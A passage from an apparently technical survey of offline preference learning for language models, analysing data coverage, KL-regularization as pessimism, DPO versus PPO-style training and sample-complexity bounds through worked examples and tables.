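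Pre-training minimizes a loss that corresponds to KL divergence from the training data, and low KL divergence implies good coverage. But the resulting bound on the number of draws is about $e^{D_{\text{KL}}/\varepsilon}$ for an error of $\varepsilon$. If the divergence over whole responses is 5 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about $5\times10^{21}$. Chen and colleagues prove a much better bound directly for next-token prediction. In a linear model with few features, coverage improves at a rate that barely depends on response length. In their graph-reasoning experiments, coverage sometimes worsened during training while the KL divergence kept improving, so the checkpoint with the lowest divergence was not always the best starting point.

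These results assume that the pre-training data contain good responses to the task. An uncovered fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data distribution can cause an error of $10\varepsilon$ if good responses make up 10% of that distribution, and $1{,}000\varepsilon$ if they make up 0.1%.

Coverage that is enough for search may also be too low for offline learning. If a model gives the right answer once in a million attempts, a developer with an automatic checker can find it by sampling a few million times. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons from the same model would have only an 18% chance of containing that answer.

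Fresh labels remove the two-world limit because the learner can try the novel answer and have it judged. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) explains that the number of labels needed then depends on the policy class instead of a dataset's coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) show in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that coverage still determines how much computation is needed. Their learner can request a reward for any response it samples, and it aims to maximize the regularized value over policies that are KL-regularized optima for linear rewards.

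With $d$ features, earlier work had shown that about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rewards suffice in this setting even if $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ covers good responses poorly. Foster and colleagues construct problems with one hidden good response and rewards that differ by at most 1. On these problems, any algorithm must either request rewards for at least an eighth as many responses as exist, or draw a number of samples of order

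$$\min\left\{C_\infty,\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;e^{\beta^2d/2}\right\},$$

where $C_\infty$ limits the largest density ratio of the regularized optimum. The learner can search through the possible reward weights, which takes exponentially long in $d$, or sample from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ until the hidden response turns up. At $\beta=0.05$ with 8,000 features, the second and third terms are both about 22,000.

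Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose computation grows only polynomially with $C_\infty$. In its first phase, it draws many responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ but requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ in a direction it has not yet explored. In the second, it repeatedly refits the reward, uses that estimate to sample a new pair, and requests rewards for the pair. Poor coverage increases the number of responses it must sample, but the total number of rewards it needs does not depend on $C_\infty$. To judge whether real models have good coverage, they rely on earlier experiments in which repeated sampling from pretrained models often found good answers.

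*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a linear model that writes its answer one token at a time and gets a reward only if the whole answer is correct. If the model initially gives the correct answer with probability $\alpha$, the number of reward queries needed grows roughly as $1/\alpha$. When the initial model is little better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Checking each token as the model writes it avoids this exponential growth. With 20 tokens and ten choices per token, guessing the whole answer at once takes about $10^{20}$ attempts, while guessing one token at a time takes about 200.

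*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests the idea on real models by rewarding them for producing a particular quotation. Models that initially had almost no probability of producing it, including the unmodified Qwen3-8B Base, did not learn it at all from this reward alone.

However, good initial coverage does not guarantee success. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO, with a known true reward and exact gradients. It constructs a problem in which the initial model needs at most six draws on average to produce an optimal response. Training steadily raises the average reward, but the probability of an optimal response first falls to nearly zero, and recovery takes a number of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. A KL penalty towards the initial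 model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy also allows the collapse. Repeatedly resetting the penalty's reference to the latest policy helps, because each round can use a strong penalty and still make progress.

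## Whether a KL penalty supplies pessimism

A KL penalty keeps a policy near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ without requiring confidence widths to be computed. Huang and colleagues note that most existing offline methods rely on it. But it works as pessimism only if it penalizes a policy more for favouring responses whose learned rewards are less certain. Success here is measured by the true average reward $J$, without the KL penalty. KL-regularized methods have better guarantees when the objective includes the penalty.

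### How KL divergence treats rare responses

KL divergence is the average under $\pi$ of the logarithm of the density ratio, while $C^\pi$ is the average under $\pi$ of the ratio itself. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one response to 0.01 and scales all the others down proportionally. The table shows how both measures vary with the response's probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

| Reference probability | KL divergence | $C^\pi$ |
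|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.04 | 2 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.08 | 101 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.22 | $10^8$ |
| $10^{-470}$ | 10.8 | $10^{466}$ |

A dataset of 10,000 comparisons has about a 2% chance of containing the response in the second row, so the learned reward for that response may be little better than a guess. If that reward is 1 higher than the average for other responses, the change raises the learned value by 0.01. At $\beta=0.1$ the KL penalty is 0.008, so the change increases the penalized objective.

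By Jensen's inequality, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\log C^\pi$. Good coverage therefore implies a small KL divergence, but a small KL divergence does not imply good coverage.

The logarithm also determines how strong the penalty has to be. Suppose $\hat r$ is exact except on one response with reference probability $1/n$, where it is too high by 1. Its mean squared error on the data is then $1/n$, about what $n$ comparisons would give. If a policy gives this response with probability $p$, $\hat r$ overestimates the policy's value by $p$, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most about $p\log n$. So $\beta$ has to be at least about $1/\log n$ to stop the policy from moving heavily towards the response. Increasing the data from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million lowers this threshold only from 0.11 to 0.05.

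The closed form of the KL-regularized optimum leads to the same condition. If the learned rewards span a range $R$, then

$$\frac{\pi_{\hat r}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\le e^{R/\beta},$$

and the ratio comes close to this limit when the top-scoring response is rare and all the others have the lowest score. For $R=1$, the limit is 7.4 at $\beta=0.5$, 148 at $\beta=0.2$, about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and about 490 million at $\beta=0.05$.

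### An example with four responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with one prompt and four responses, whose reference probabilities depend on the number of comparisons $n$. The probabilities for $n=100$ are as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 1/200 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 1/200 | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 98/200 | 0 | 0 |

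The learner knows that one of the two reward functions is true. They differ only on the good and bad responses, and with probability $0.99^{200}\approx0.13$ neither of these appears among the 200 responses in the data. Every informative comparison is then between the safe response and the poor one. Both reward functions give the same reward gap between those two, so they fit the labels equally well and maximum likelihood may return the wrong one.

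No method could reliably find the good response from such data. But the safe response makes up half the data, so a policy that always gives it has $C^\pi=2$. That policy's true value is 0.5, and a pessimistic learner should achieve a value close to this. The next table gives the KL-regularized optimum for the wrong reward.

| β | Probability of safe response | Probability of bad response | Average learned reward | Average true reward | Loss against always safe |
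|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.50 |

At $\beta=0.1$, the factor for the bad response is $e^{10}\approx22{,}026$, which turns its reference probability of 0.005 into a weight of 110. The safe response has a weight of $0.5e^5\approx74$. After normalization, the bad response gets about 60% of the probability, and the average true reward falls below the reference policy's 0.255. The KL divergence is only 2.7, although $C^\pi$ is 71.

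DPO can return this policy because it implicitly fits the same reward. Both responses in the data then become less likely than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the lost probability goes to a response that annotators never saw. Huang and colleagues suggest this could help explain why the same thing often happens in real DPO training.

### Why a better choice of β is not enough

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 removes most of the loss, so the one-prompt example does not by itself show that KL regularization fails. For general $n$, the bad response is about $e^{1/(2\beta)}/n$ times as likely as the safe one, and the poor response is about $e^{-1/(2\beta)}$ times as likely as the safe one. A smaller $\beta$ increases the first ratio and reduces the second. The two ratios are equal at $\beta=1/\log n$, where the loss is about $1/\sqrt n$, which matches the rate of pessimistic methods.

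Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt, equally likely and with the same reference probabilities. On this prompt, both candidate reward functions correctly give the safe response a reward of $\zeta=\log2/(2\log n)$ and the others a reward of 0. This gap is so small that the policy strongly favors the safe response only if $\beta$ is small. When $\beta\ge1/(2\log n)$, the factor $e^{\zeta/\beta}$ is at most 2, so the policy gives the safe response at most two-thirds of the time. When $\beta$ is smaller, the policy gives the bad response more often than the safe one on the original prompt.

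The same $\beta$ must be used for both prompts. If ties are broken unfavorably, then with probability at least 0.06 the loss relative to always giving the safe response is at least $1/16$ for $\beta\le1/(2\log n)$ and at least $\log2/(16\log n)$ for larger $\beta$. The same bounds hold for DPO with an added imitation loss. A separate $\beta$ for each prompt would avoid this failure, but choosing these values would require knowing on which prompts the learner's reward is unreliable.

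The next table gives the loss at the best $\beta$ when maximum likelihood returns the wrong reward. The reference probabilities and $\zeta$ change with $n$, so each row is a different problem.

| Comparisons | Best β | Loss at the best β | $1/\sqrt n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.057 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.013 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 | 0.0057 | 0.001 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.0039 | 0.0001 |

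The KL penalty does well with 100 comparisons, but the theorem is about how the loss shrinks as data accumulate. Between a million and 100 million comparisons, the loss falls by only about a third. To guarantee a loss below 0.001 on all such problems with more than 94% confidence, a KL-regularized method would need at least $e^{43}$ comparisons, or several billion billion. If the loss shrank at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, with constants set to one, a million would be enough.

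A KL-regularized method can achieve the slow rate in general. Combining the earlier bound for plug-in methods with the limit on the density ratio gives, up to constants,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{e^{R/\beta}}{n}}+\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

With $\beta=2R/\log n$, the second term is $n^{-1/4}$ and the third is $2R\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})/\log n$. The learned policy therefore eventually matches any comparator the data cover, but halving the third term requires squaring the number of comparisons.

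### Where training enforces the penalty

These results assume that training finds the exact KL-regularized optimum for a bounded learned reward. Song and colleagues show that DPO may not keep the KL divergence finite. Suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives each of two responses half the time and never gives a third, and the regularized optimum gives the first two with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A policy with probabilities 0.07, 0.03 and 0.90 has infinite KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ but the same ratio between the first two responses. DPO's loss depends only on that ratio, because the third response never appears in the data, so both policies have the same loss.

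The failure persists even if DPO's implicit reward is accurate on the data in absolute terms as well as in its differences. Suppose it is 0.01 too low for both covered responses. At $\beta=0.05$, each then has $e^{-0.2}\approx82\%$ of its optimal probability, leaving about 18% for the third response. Song and colleagues prove that whenever some response has no coverage, DPO and its variant IPO can return such a policy.

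They subtract the KL cost from the reward, so the value of such a policy is minus infinity. The loss in true reward is finite, but it can be large because the third response may be the worst one. A real language model gives every string some positive probability, so the KL divergence would be very large instead of infinite.

Conversely, all-policy coverage is sufficient for DPO. If no policy's density ratio exceeds $C$ and the implicit reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$, DPO's loss is at most of order $C\sqrt\varepsilon$.

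PPO-style training avoids the first failure because it estimates the penalty on responses sampled from the current policy. If the policy starts giving the third response, that response appears in the samples with a very large log-ratio. Song and colleagues call these methods online, although they require no new labels. If learned rewards span a range $R$, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $R/\beta$. The reference policy has zero penalty, so the optimal policy's expected learned reward must exceed the reference policy's by at least $\beta$ times the divergence, and this gain cannot exceed $R$.

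The data then only need to cover policies within that distance of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a condition called KL-ball coverage. The loss is at most of order $C_\kappa\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the learned reward's mean squared error and $C_\kappa$ is the largest density ratio of any policy with a KL divergence of at most $\kappa=R/\beta$. The coefficient $C_\kappa$ never exceeds the one for all policies. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses the same coverage condition.

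The coefficient can still be huge. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the ball has a radius of 10. It can contain a policy that gives one response half the time after multiplying its probability by about a billion, whereas the exact regularized optimum never multiplies any response's probability by more than about 22,000. As *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, a KL constraint determines which policies the data must cover but doesn't guarantee a bounded density ratio.

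Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) had already used a version of this condition in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* to prove a guarantee for the true reward without explicit pessimism. They assume that the data cover the comparator and every policy within a certain KL divergence of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. But to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, they make the penalty proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the required radius grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, a comparator whose largest density ratio is $e$, and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the radius is 108,000. The condition is then close to all-policy coverage, since even a policy that always gave one particular string of reference probability $10^{-470}$ would have a KL divergence of only about 1,082.

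Song and colleagues conjecture that covering the comparator alone is not enough for KL-regularized training. The construction of Huang and colleagues rules out any rate faster than $1/\log n$ for the true reward, but it does not settle the conjecture, because Song and colleagues' objective also includes the KL penalty.

### Experiments with penalties on the policy's own samples

Song and colleagues built an algorithm, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), that adds the missing penalty to DPO. At each step it computes the DPO loss on a batch of comparisons and samples unlabelled responses from the current policy to estimate and penalize the KL divergence. They tested it on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, and averaged the results over three runs.

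| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for general chat. Its length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 26.0% before this training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, DPO lowered its score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

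In Chang and colleagues' experiments on the same summarization task, also with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, PPO won 62.3% of comparisons with human-written summaries at a KL divergence of 16.3, while DPO won 52.6% at 37.3. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO still does worse than PPO-style training, so the penalty may explain only part of PPO's advantage. They suggest that a separately trained reward model might generalize better.

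*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) also attributes the greater degradation of offline methods to regularization that uses only the dataset's responses. But it cites experiments in which neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the gap between online and offline methods.

Moving probability to responses outside the data can help. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, rewards were linear in 16 features, and 10,000 comparisons covered 50 of 100 responses. The best response was outside the data, but the covered responses were enough to determine all 16 weights. Both DPO and KL-regularized training on a learned reward made the best response more likely, even as the preferred responses in the data became less likely. In a second simulation, the responses shared no features, and DPO raised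 the average probability of uncovered responses even though it had no information about their rewards.

### The case for KL in practice

A strong penalty is a safeguard. At $\beta=0.5$, any learned reward with a range of 1 produces a policy with $C^\pi$ of at most 7.4, so the average error under the policy is at most 2.7 times the root-mean-square error on the data, however badly the reward extrapolates. But the penalty also stops the policy from moving far towards rare responses that really are good.

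In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), PPO on an ordinary learned reward model performed much better with a KL penalty than without one. When the reward model was trained to be pessimistic, PPO did better without the penalty, apparently because the penalty excluded good policies.

Developers also limit how long they train. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with DPO on the summarization task and measured its win rate against the summaries used to train the reference policy. At $\beta=0.05$, the win rate was 55.8% after one pass over the data, 50.3% after two and 38.0% after four. With a weaker penalty, $\beta=0.005$, it was 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four. Stopping early helped at both settings, but one pass was too many at the weaker penalty. To choose a stopping point, developers need a measure of quality other than the learned reward.

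Resetting the penalty's reference to the latest policy, as in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, does not protect against a wrong reward. If the learned reward stays fixed and each round reaches its optimum, $k$ rounds at strength $\beta$ give a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{k\hat r/\beta}$, the same as one round at strength $\beta/k$. In the four-response example, five rounds at the fairly safe setting of $\beta=0.5$ would give the bad response a probability of 60%.

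Collecting new labels between rounds changes this. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues that a first batch of comparisons can move the policy towards better responses, so that the next batch, sampled from the new policy, covers them better. New samples also expose errors in the reward. If annotators compared 100 pairs from the policy that gives the bad response 60% of the time, about 48 pairs would compare it with the safe response. The true reward would then fit those labels better than the wrong reward with about 95% probability.

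Even without new labels, plug-in methods can learn quickly on a fixed problem. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) evaluates only the response that the learned reward ranks highest. The main assumptions are that the reward class contains the true reward and that, under every reward in the class, the best response beats all others by at least some fixed margin. The expected loss from choosing the top-ranked response then falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

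Kang's result does not contradict the lower bound, because the two rare responses in the lower bound become rarer as the dataset grows. If their reference probabilities stayed at 1/200 each, the chance that neither appeared in 1,000 comparisons would be about two in a billion. The labels would still be noisy, but the chance of picking the wrong reward would also fall exponentially as the dataset grew. Kang's result applies when developers collect more data for a fixed set of possible responses and rewards. Text has so many possible strings that the rate may be too slow to matter.

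## Sample complexity when the KL cost is part of the goal

The earlier failures of the KL penalty all concern the true average reward. Much recent theory instead uses a policy's regularized value $J_\beta$, which subtracts the KL cost from that average. By this measure, the number of labels needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ can grow as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Plug-in methods also have much better guarantees, although they can still fail when $\beta$ is small.

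### A loss that is quadratic in the reward error

Let the comparator $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest regularized value. The first section's derivation of the regularized optimum gives the loss of any other policy exactly:

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)=\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The KL divergence between two nearby policies grows with the square of the distance between them, so small reward errors cause very little loss in the regularized objective. Suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ chooses each of two responses with probability 1/2. One response is truly better, but the learned reward favors the other by the same margin, so the error in the reward gap is twice the true gap. The table compares a greedy learner's loss in true reward with the regularized loss.

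| Error in the reward gap | Greedy loss in true reward | Regularized loss, β = 0.1 | Regularized loss, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.152 | 0.0199 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.0012 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0031 | 0.0003 |

Halving the reward error halves the greedy loss but divides the regularized loss at $\beta=1$ by four. At $\beta=0.1$, the regularized loss falls by nearly a factor of four when the error is small compared with $\beta$, and by less when the error is larger. Reward errors typically shrink as $1/\sqrt n$ on responses that the data cover, so their squares shrink as $1/n$.

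### What the regularized value hides

This measure makes sense if the KL penalty stands for something developers want, such as the varied and natural text that Xiong and colleagues had in mind. It makes less sense if the penalty is only a safeguard against errors in the reward, because users don't benefit from a low KL divergence in itself.

A policy can have zero regularized loss and still earn a modest reward. In the first section's three-response example, the regularized optimum at $\beta=1$ has zero loss but an average reward of 1.06, while always giving response C would earn 2.

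The regularized loss can also understate a drop in true reward. If every learned reward in that example is 10% too small, the average true reward falls from 1.06 to 1.00, but the regularized loss is only 0.003 because a lower KL cost offsets nearly all of the lost reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average true rewards of $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$ differ by at most $\sqrt{\text{loss}/(2\beta)}$, by Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound relating KL divergence to differences in probability. At $\beta=0.1$, a regularized loss of 0.001 therefore guarantees only that the average true rewards are within about 0.07.

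Nor does a fast rate for the regularized value give a fast rate for the true reward. Since no policy has a higher regularized value than $\pi^*$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le\big(J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\big)+\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If the first term is about $C/(\beta n)$ and the divergence in the second is $K$, the bound is smallest at $\beta=\sqrt{C/(nK)}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{CK/n}$, the usual slow rate. Lowering $\beta$ also changes $\pi^*$ and can make its coverage worse, so $C$ may grow.

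### Where the square comes from

Zhao and colleagues build their analysis on a path of policies from $\pi^*$ to $\hat\pi$. Let $e=\hat r-r^*$ be the reward error, and for $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 define

$$r_\gamma=r^*+\gamma e,\qquad \pi_\gamma(a\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r_\gamma(x,a)/\beta}.$$

At $\gamma=0$ this policy is $\pi^*$, and at $\gamma=1$ it is $\hat\pi$. A small increase in $\gamma$ changes the probability of a response at the rate

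$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\pi_\gamma(a\mid x)\big(e(x,a)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[e]\big).$$

Because $\pi_\gamma$ is already optimal for $r_\gamma$, this shift would cost nothing to first order if $r_\gamma$ were the true reward. The actual cost comes from the difference between $r_\gamma$ and $r^*$, which is $\gamma e$. Multiplying the shift by this difference and summing over responses shows that the regularized loss grows at the rate $(\gamma/\beta)\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_\gamma}(e)$, where the variance is over responses to the same prompt. By the mean value theorem, the total loss equals this rate at some point on the path, so for some $\gamma$,

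$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}\big[e^2\big].$$

The error enters twice, because it determines both how far the policy moves and how much each unit of movement lowers the objective. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change the variance, so the argument also works for rewards learned from comparisons.

The difficulty is that the intermediate policy $\pi_\gamma$ depends on the learned reward $\hat r$. If $\hat r$ overestimates the reward of a response that is rare in the data, $\pi_\gamma$ may favor that response, and the data provide little information about the error in its estimated reward. An earlier analysis based on this inequality therefore assumed all-policy coverage.

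### How pessimism removes the intermediate policy

Suppose the learner uses a lower confidence bound $\underline r=\hat r-\Gamma$ in place of $\hat r$. With high probability, the error $e=\underline r-r^*$ is then never positive. Moving along the path from $\pi^*$ to the learned policy lowers $r_\gamma$ most where $e$ is most negative, which is also where $e^2$ is largest. Probability therefore moves away from the largest squared errors:

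$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}\big[e^2\big]=\frac1\beta\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_\gamma}\big(e^2,e\big)\le0.$$

The average squared error is thus largest at $\pi^*$ itself. Since $|e|$ is at most $2\Gamma$,

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\frac4\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma(x,a)^2\big].$$

The bound involves only the comparator's responses, so single-policy coverage is enough. Xiong and colleagues had earlier analyzed the same kind of algorithm and obtained a bound proportional to the average width instead of its square. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the usual pessimism proof, which cancels the KL terms and so makes no use of their curvature.

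Overestimating a reward can reduce the regularized value far more than underestimating it by the same amount. Suppose all responses have a true reward of 0, and one has a reference probability of one in a million. At $\beta=0.1$, overestimating its reward by 1 raises its probability to 2.2% and lowers the regularized value by 0.019. Underestimating it by 1 lowers the value by only 0.0000001. At $\beta=1$, both errors lower the value by about 0.000001 or less, so the direction of the error hardly matters.

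### Upper and lower bounds

Let $N$ be the number of reward functions in the class $\mathcal R$, or the number needed to approximate it closely if the class is infinite. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Zhao and colleagues prove that their pessimistic method reaches a regularized loss of $\varepsilon$ with

$$n\approx\frac{D^2_{\pi^*}\log N}{\beta\varepsilon}$$

ratings, where $D^2_{\pi^*}$ is the average of the coverage measure $D^2(x,a)$ under $\pi^*$. They also prove that on some problems every method needs at least on the order of

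$$\frac{C^{\pi^*}_\infty\log N}{\varepsilon\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\}}$$

ratings, where $C^{\pi^*}_\infty$ is the largest density ratio of $\pi^*$. This result applies when $\beta$ is below about 0.36 and the permitted density ratio is between 2 and $e^{1/(4\beta)}$.

The bound has two regimes because of the maximum in its denominator. With $\beta=0.1$, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 increases the bound tenfold. If $\beta$ is smaller than both values of $\varepsilon$, the same reduction increases it a hundredfold, as it would without regularization.

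The hard problems have two responses per prompt, one of which $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives only $1/C$ of the time. The rare response's reward is higher by just enough for the regularized optimum to give it about half the time, with the reward gap shifted by a small unknown amount $\delta$ that can be positive or negative. With $S$ prompts, the data contain about $n/(SC)$ ratings of each rare response, too few to determine the sign of $\delta$ when $|\delta|$ is about $\sqrt{SC/n}$. A wrong guess loses about $\delta^2/\beta$ if $|\delta|$ is smaller than $\beta$ and about $|\delta|$ if it is larger.

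Coverage therefore multiplies the number of ratings needed even when the fast rate applies. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 100 responses and rewards linear in 20 features. The loss under KL regularization was consistently higher when the data covered the optimum less well. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, the effect of coverage shrank as the sample grew. Zhao and colleagues also show that penalties with stronger curvature, such as chi-squared, can remove coverage from the bound when the penalty is part of the goal.

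The upper and lower bounds use different coverage coefficients . Ji and colleagues close this gap for problems with $S$ prompts and $A$ unrelated responses. Their pessimistic method computes a separate average rating and confidence width for each prompt and response. It needs about

$$\frac{SA\,C^{\pi^*}_\infty}{\varepsilon\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\}}$$

ratings, and up to logarithmic factors no method can do better in the worst case. If $SA\,C^{\pi^*}_\infty=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.1$, the change between regimes comes at about 100,000 ratings, ignoring constants. Below that number, halving the loss takes four times as many ratings, and above it, twice as many.

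The factor $A$ is surprising because the corresponding bound for the true reward does not contain it. Suppose there are 300 responses, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives each equally often, and 100 of them are equally good. A policy that always gives the same good response has a density ratio of 300. The regularized optimum at small $\beta$ spreads its probability over all 100 good responses, so its largest ratio is only about 3. But the data contain the same $n/300$ ratings of each response in both cases. The ratio of 3 is too small to reflect how hard the problem is, and the factor $A$ makes up the difference.

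A bound with this factor is useless for text, so the fast rate helps in practice only if rewards generalize across responses, as they do in the analysis by Zhao and colleagues.

A similar result holds when the penalty is the forward KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which mainly penalizes a policy for dropping responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove that pessimism again achieves a $1/\varepsilon$ rate under single-policy coverage, and that the slow rate returns when regularization is weak.

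### Fast rates without pessimism

A learner that ignores uncertainty can still achieve the $1/\varepsilon$ rate, because regularization limits how far any candidate policy can move from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the previous section's limit on the density ratio is $e^{1/\beta}$, and it applies to $\pi^*$, the plug-in policy and every policy on the path between them. Data from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ therefore cover all of these policies. Combining this limit with the squared-error inequality gives the $1/\varepsilon$ rate for the plug-in method, with $e^{1/\beta}$ in place of the comparator's coverage.

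Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use this idea to analyze learning from Bradley–Terry comparisons. Their plug-in method reaches a regularized loss of $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n\ge\frac{6\,e^{2/\beta+1}\log(N/\delta)}{\beta\varepsilon}$$

and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ generates both responses. If other policies generate them, the bound also includes a factor for how well the data cover pairs of responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

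The exponential factor $e^{2/\beta+1}$ is about 20 at $\beta=1$ and 1.3 billion at $\beta=0.1$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\log(N/\delta)=10$, the formula requires about 12,000 comparisons at $\beta=1$ and 8 trillion at $\beta=0.1$. Ji and colleagues summarize the factor as $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$, but the factor in the theorem for comparisons is $e^{2/\beta+1}$.

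The table summarizes the main bounds for a single decision, omitting constants and logarithmic factors other than $\log N$.

| Source | Labels | Method | Sufficient number | Necessary number on some problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Ratings, with an extension to comparisons | Pessimistic | $\dfrac{D^2_{\pi^*}\log N}{\beta\varepsilon}$ | $\dfrac{C^{\pi^*}_\infty\log N}{\varepsilon\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\}}$ |
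| Wu and colleagues | Comparisons | Plug-in | $\dfrac{e^{2/\beta+1}\log N}{\beta\varepsilon}$ | None given |
| Ji and colleagues | Ratings | Pessimistic | $\dfrac{SA\,C^{\pi^*}_\infty}{\varepsilon\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\}}$ | Same as the sufficient number |

Pessimistic learning from comparisons can also involve an exponential factor, but in the range of the rewards instead of $1/\beta$. In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) prove a bound proportional to $e^B$ for rewards between 0 and $B$. The factor again arises because labels carry little information about large reward gaps. Their method also handles labels that annotators reverse at random for privacy. If annotators reverse a quarter of the labels, the bound requires four times as many comparisons.

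The analysis of the greedy method leaves open whether a factor exponential in $1/\beta$ is necessary. A simplified version of the earlier four-response example shows that plug-in methods can't avoid some exponential dependence if they may break ties unfavorably. Suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives a safe response with probability 0.5, a bad response with probability about 2.3 in 100,000, and a poor response otherwise. The safe response has reward 0.5, and the other two have reward 0. The learner considers the true reward function and one other, which wrongly gives the bad response a reward of 1.

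With 10,000 comparisons, there is a 64% chance that the bad response never appears, in which case both reward functions fit the labels equally well. If the plug-in learner picks the wrong one at $\beta=0.05$, it gives the bad response half the time. Its regularized loss is then 0.47, nearly the entire regularized value of $\pi^*$. Taking the lower of the two rewards for each response would give $\pi^*$ exactly, and the largest density ratio of $\pi^*$ is only 2. At $\beta=1$, the loss from picking the wrong reward function would be less than 0.0001. More generally, the bad response's probability can be chosen for each $\beta$ so that this failure remains possible until the number of comparisons reaches about $e^{1/(2\beta)}$.

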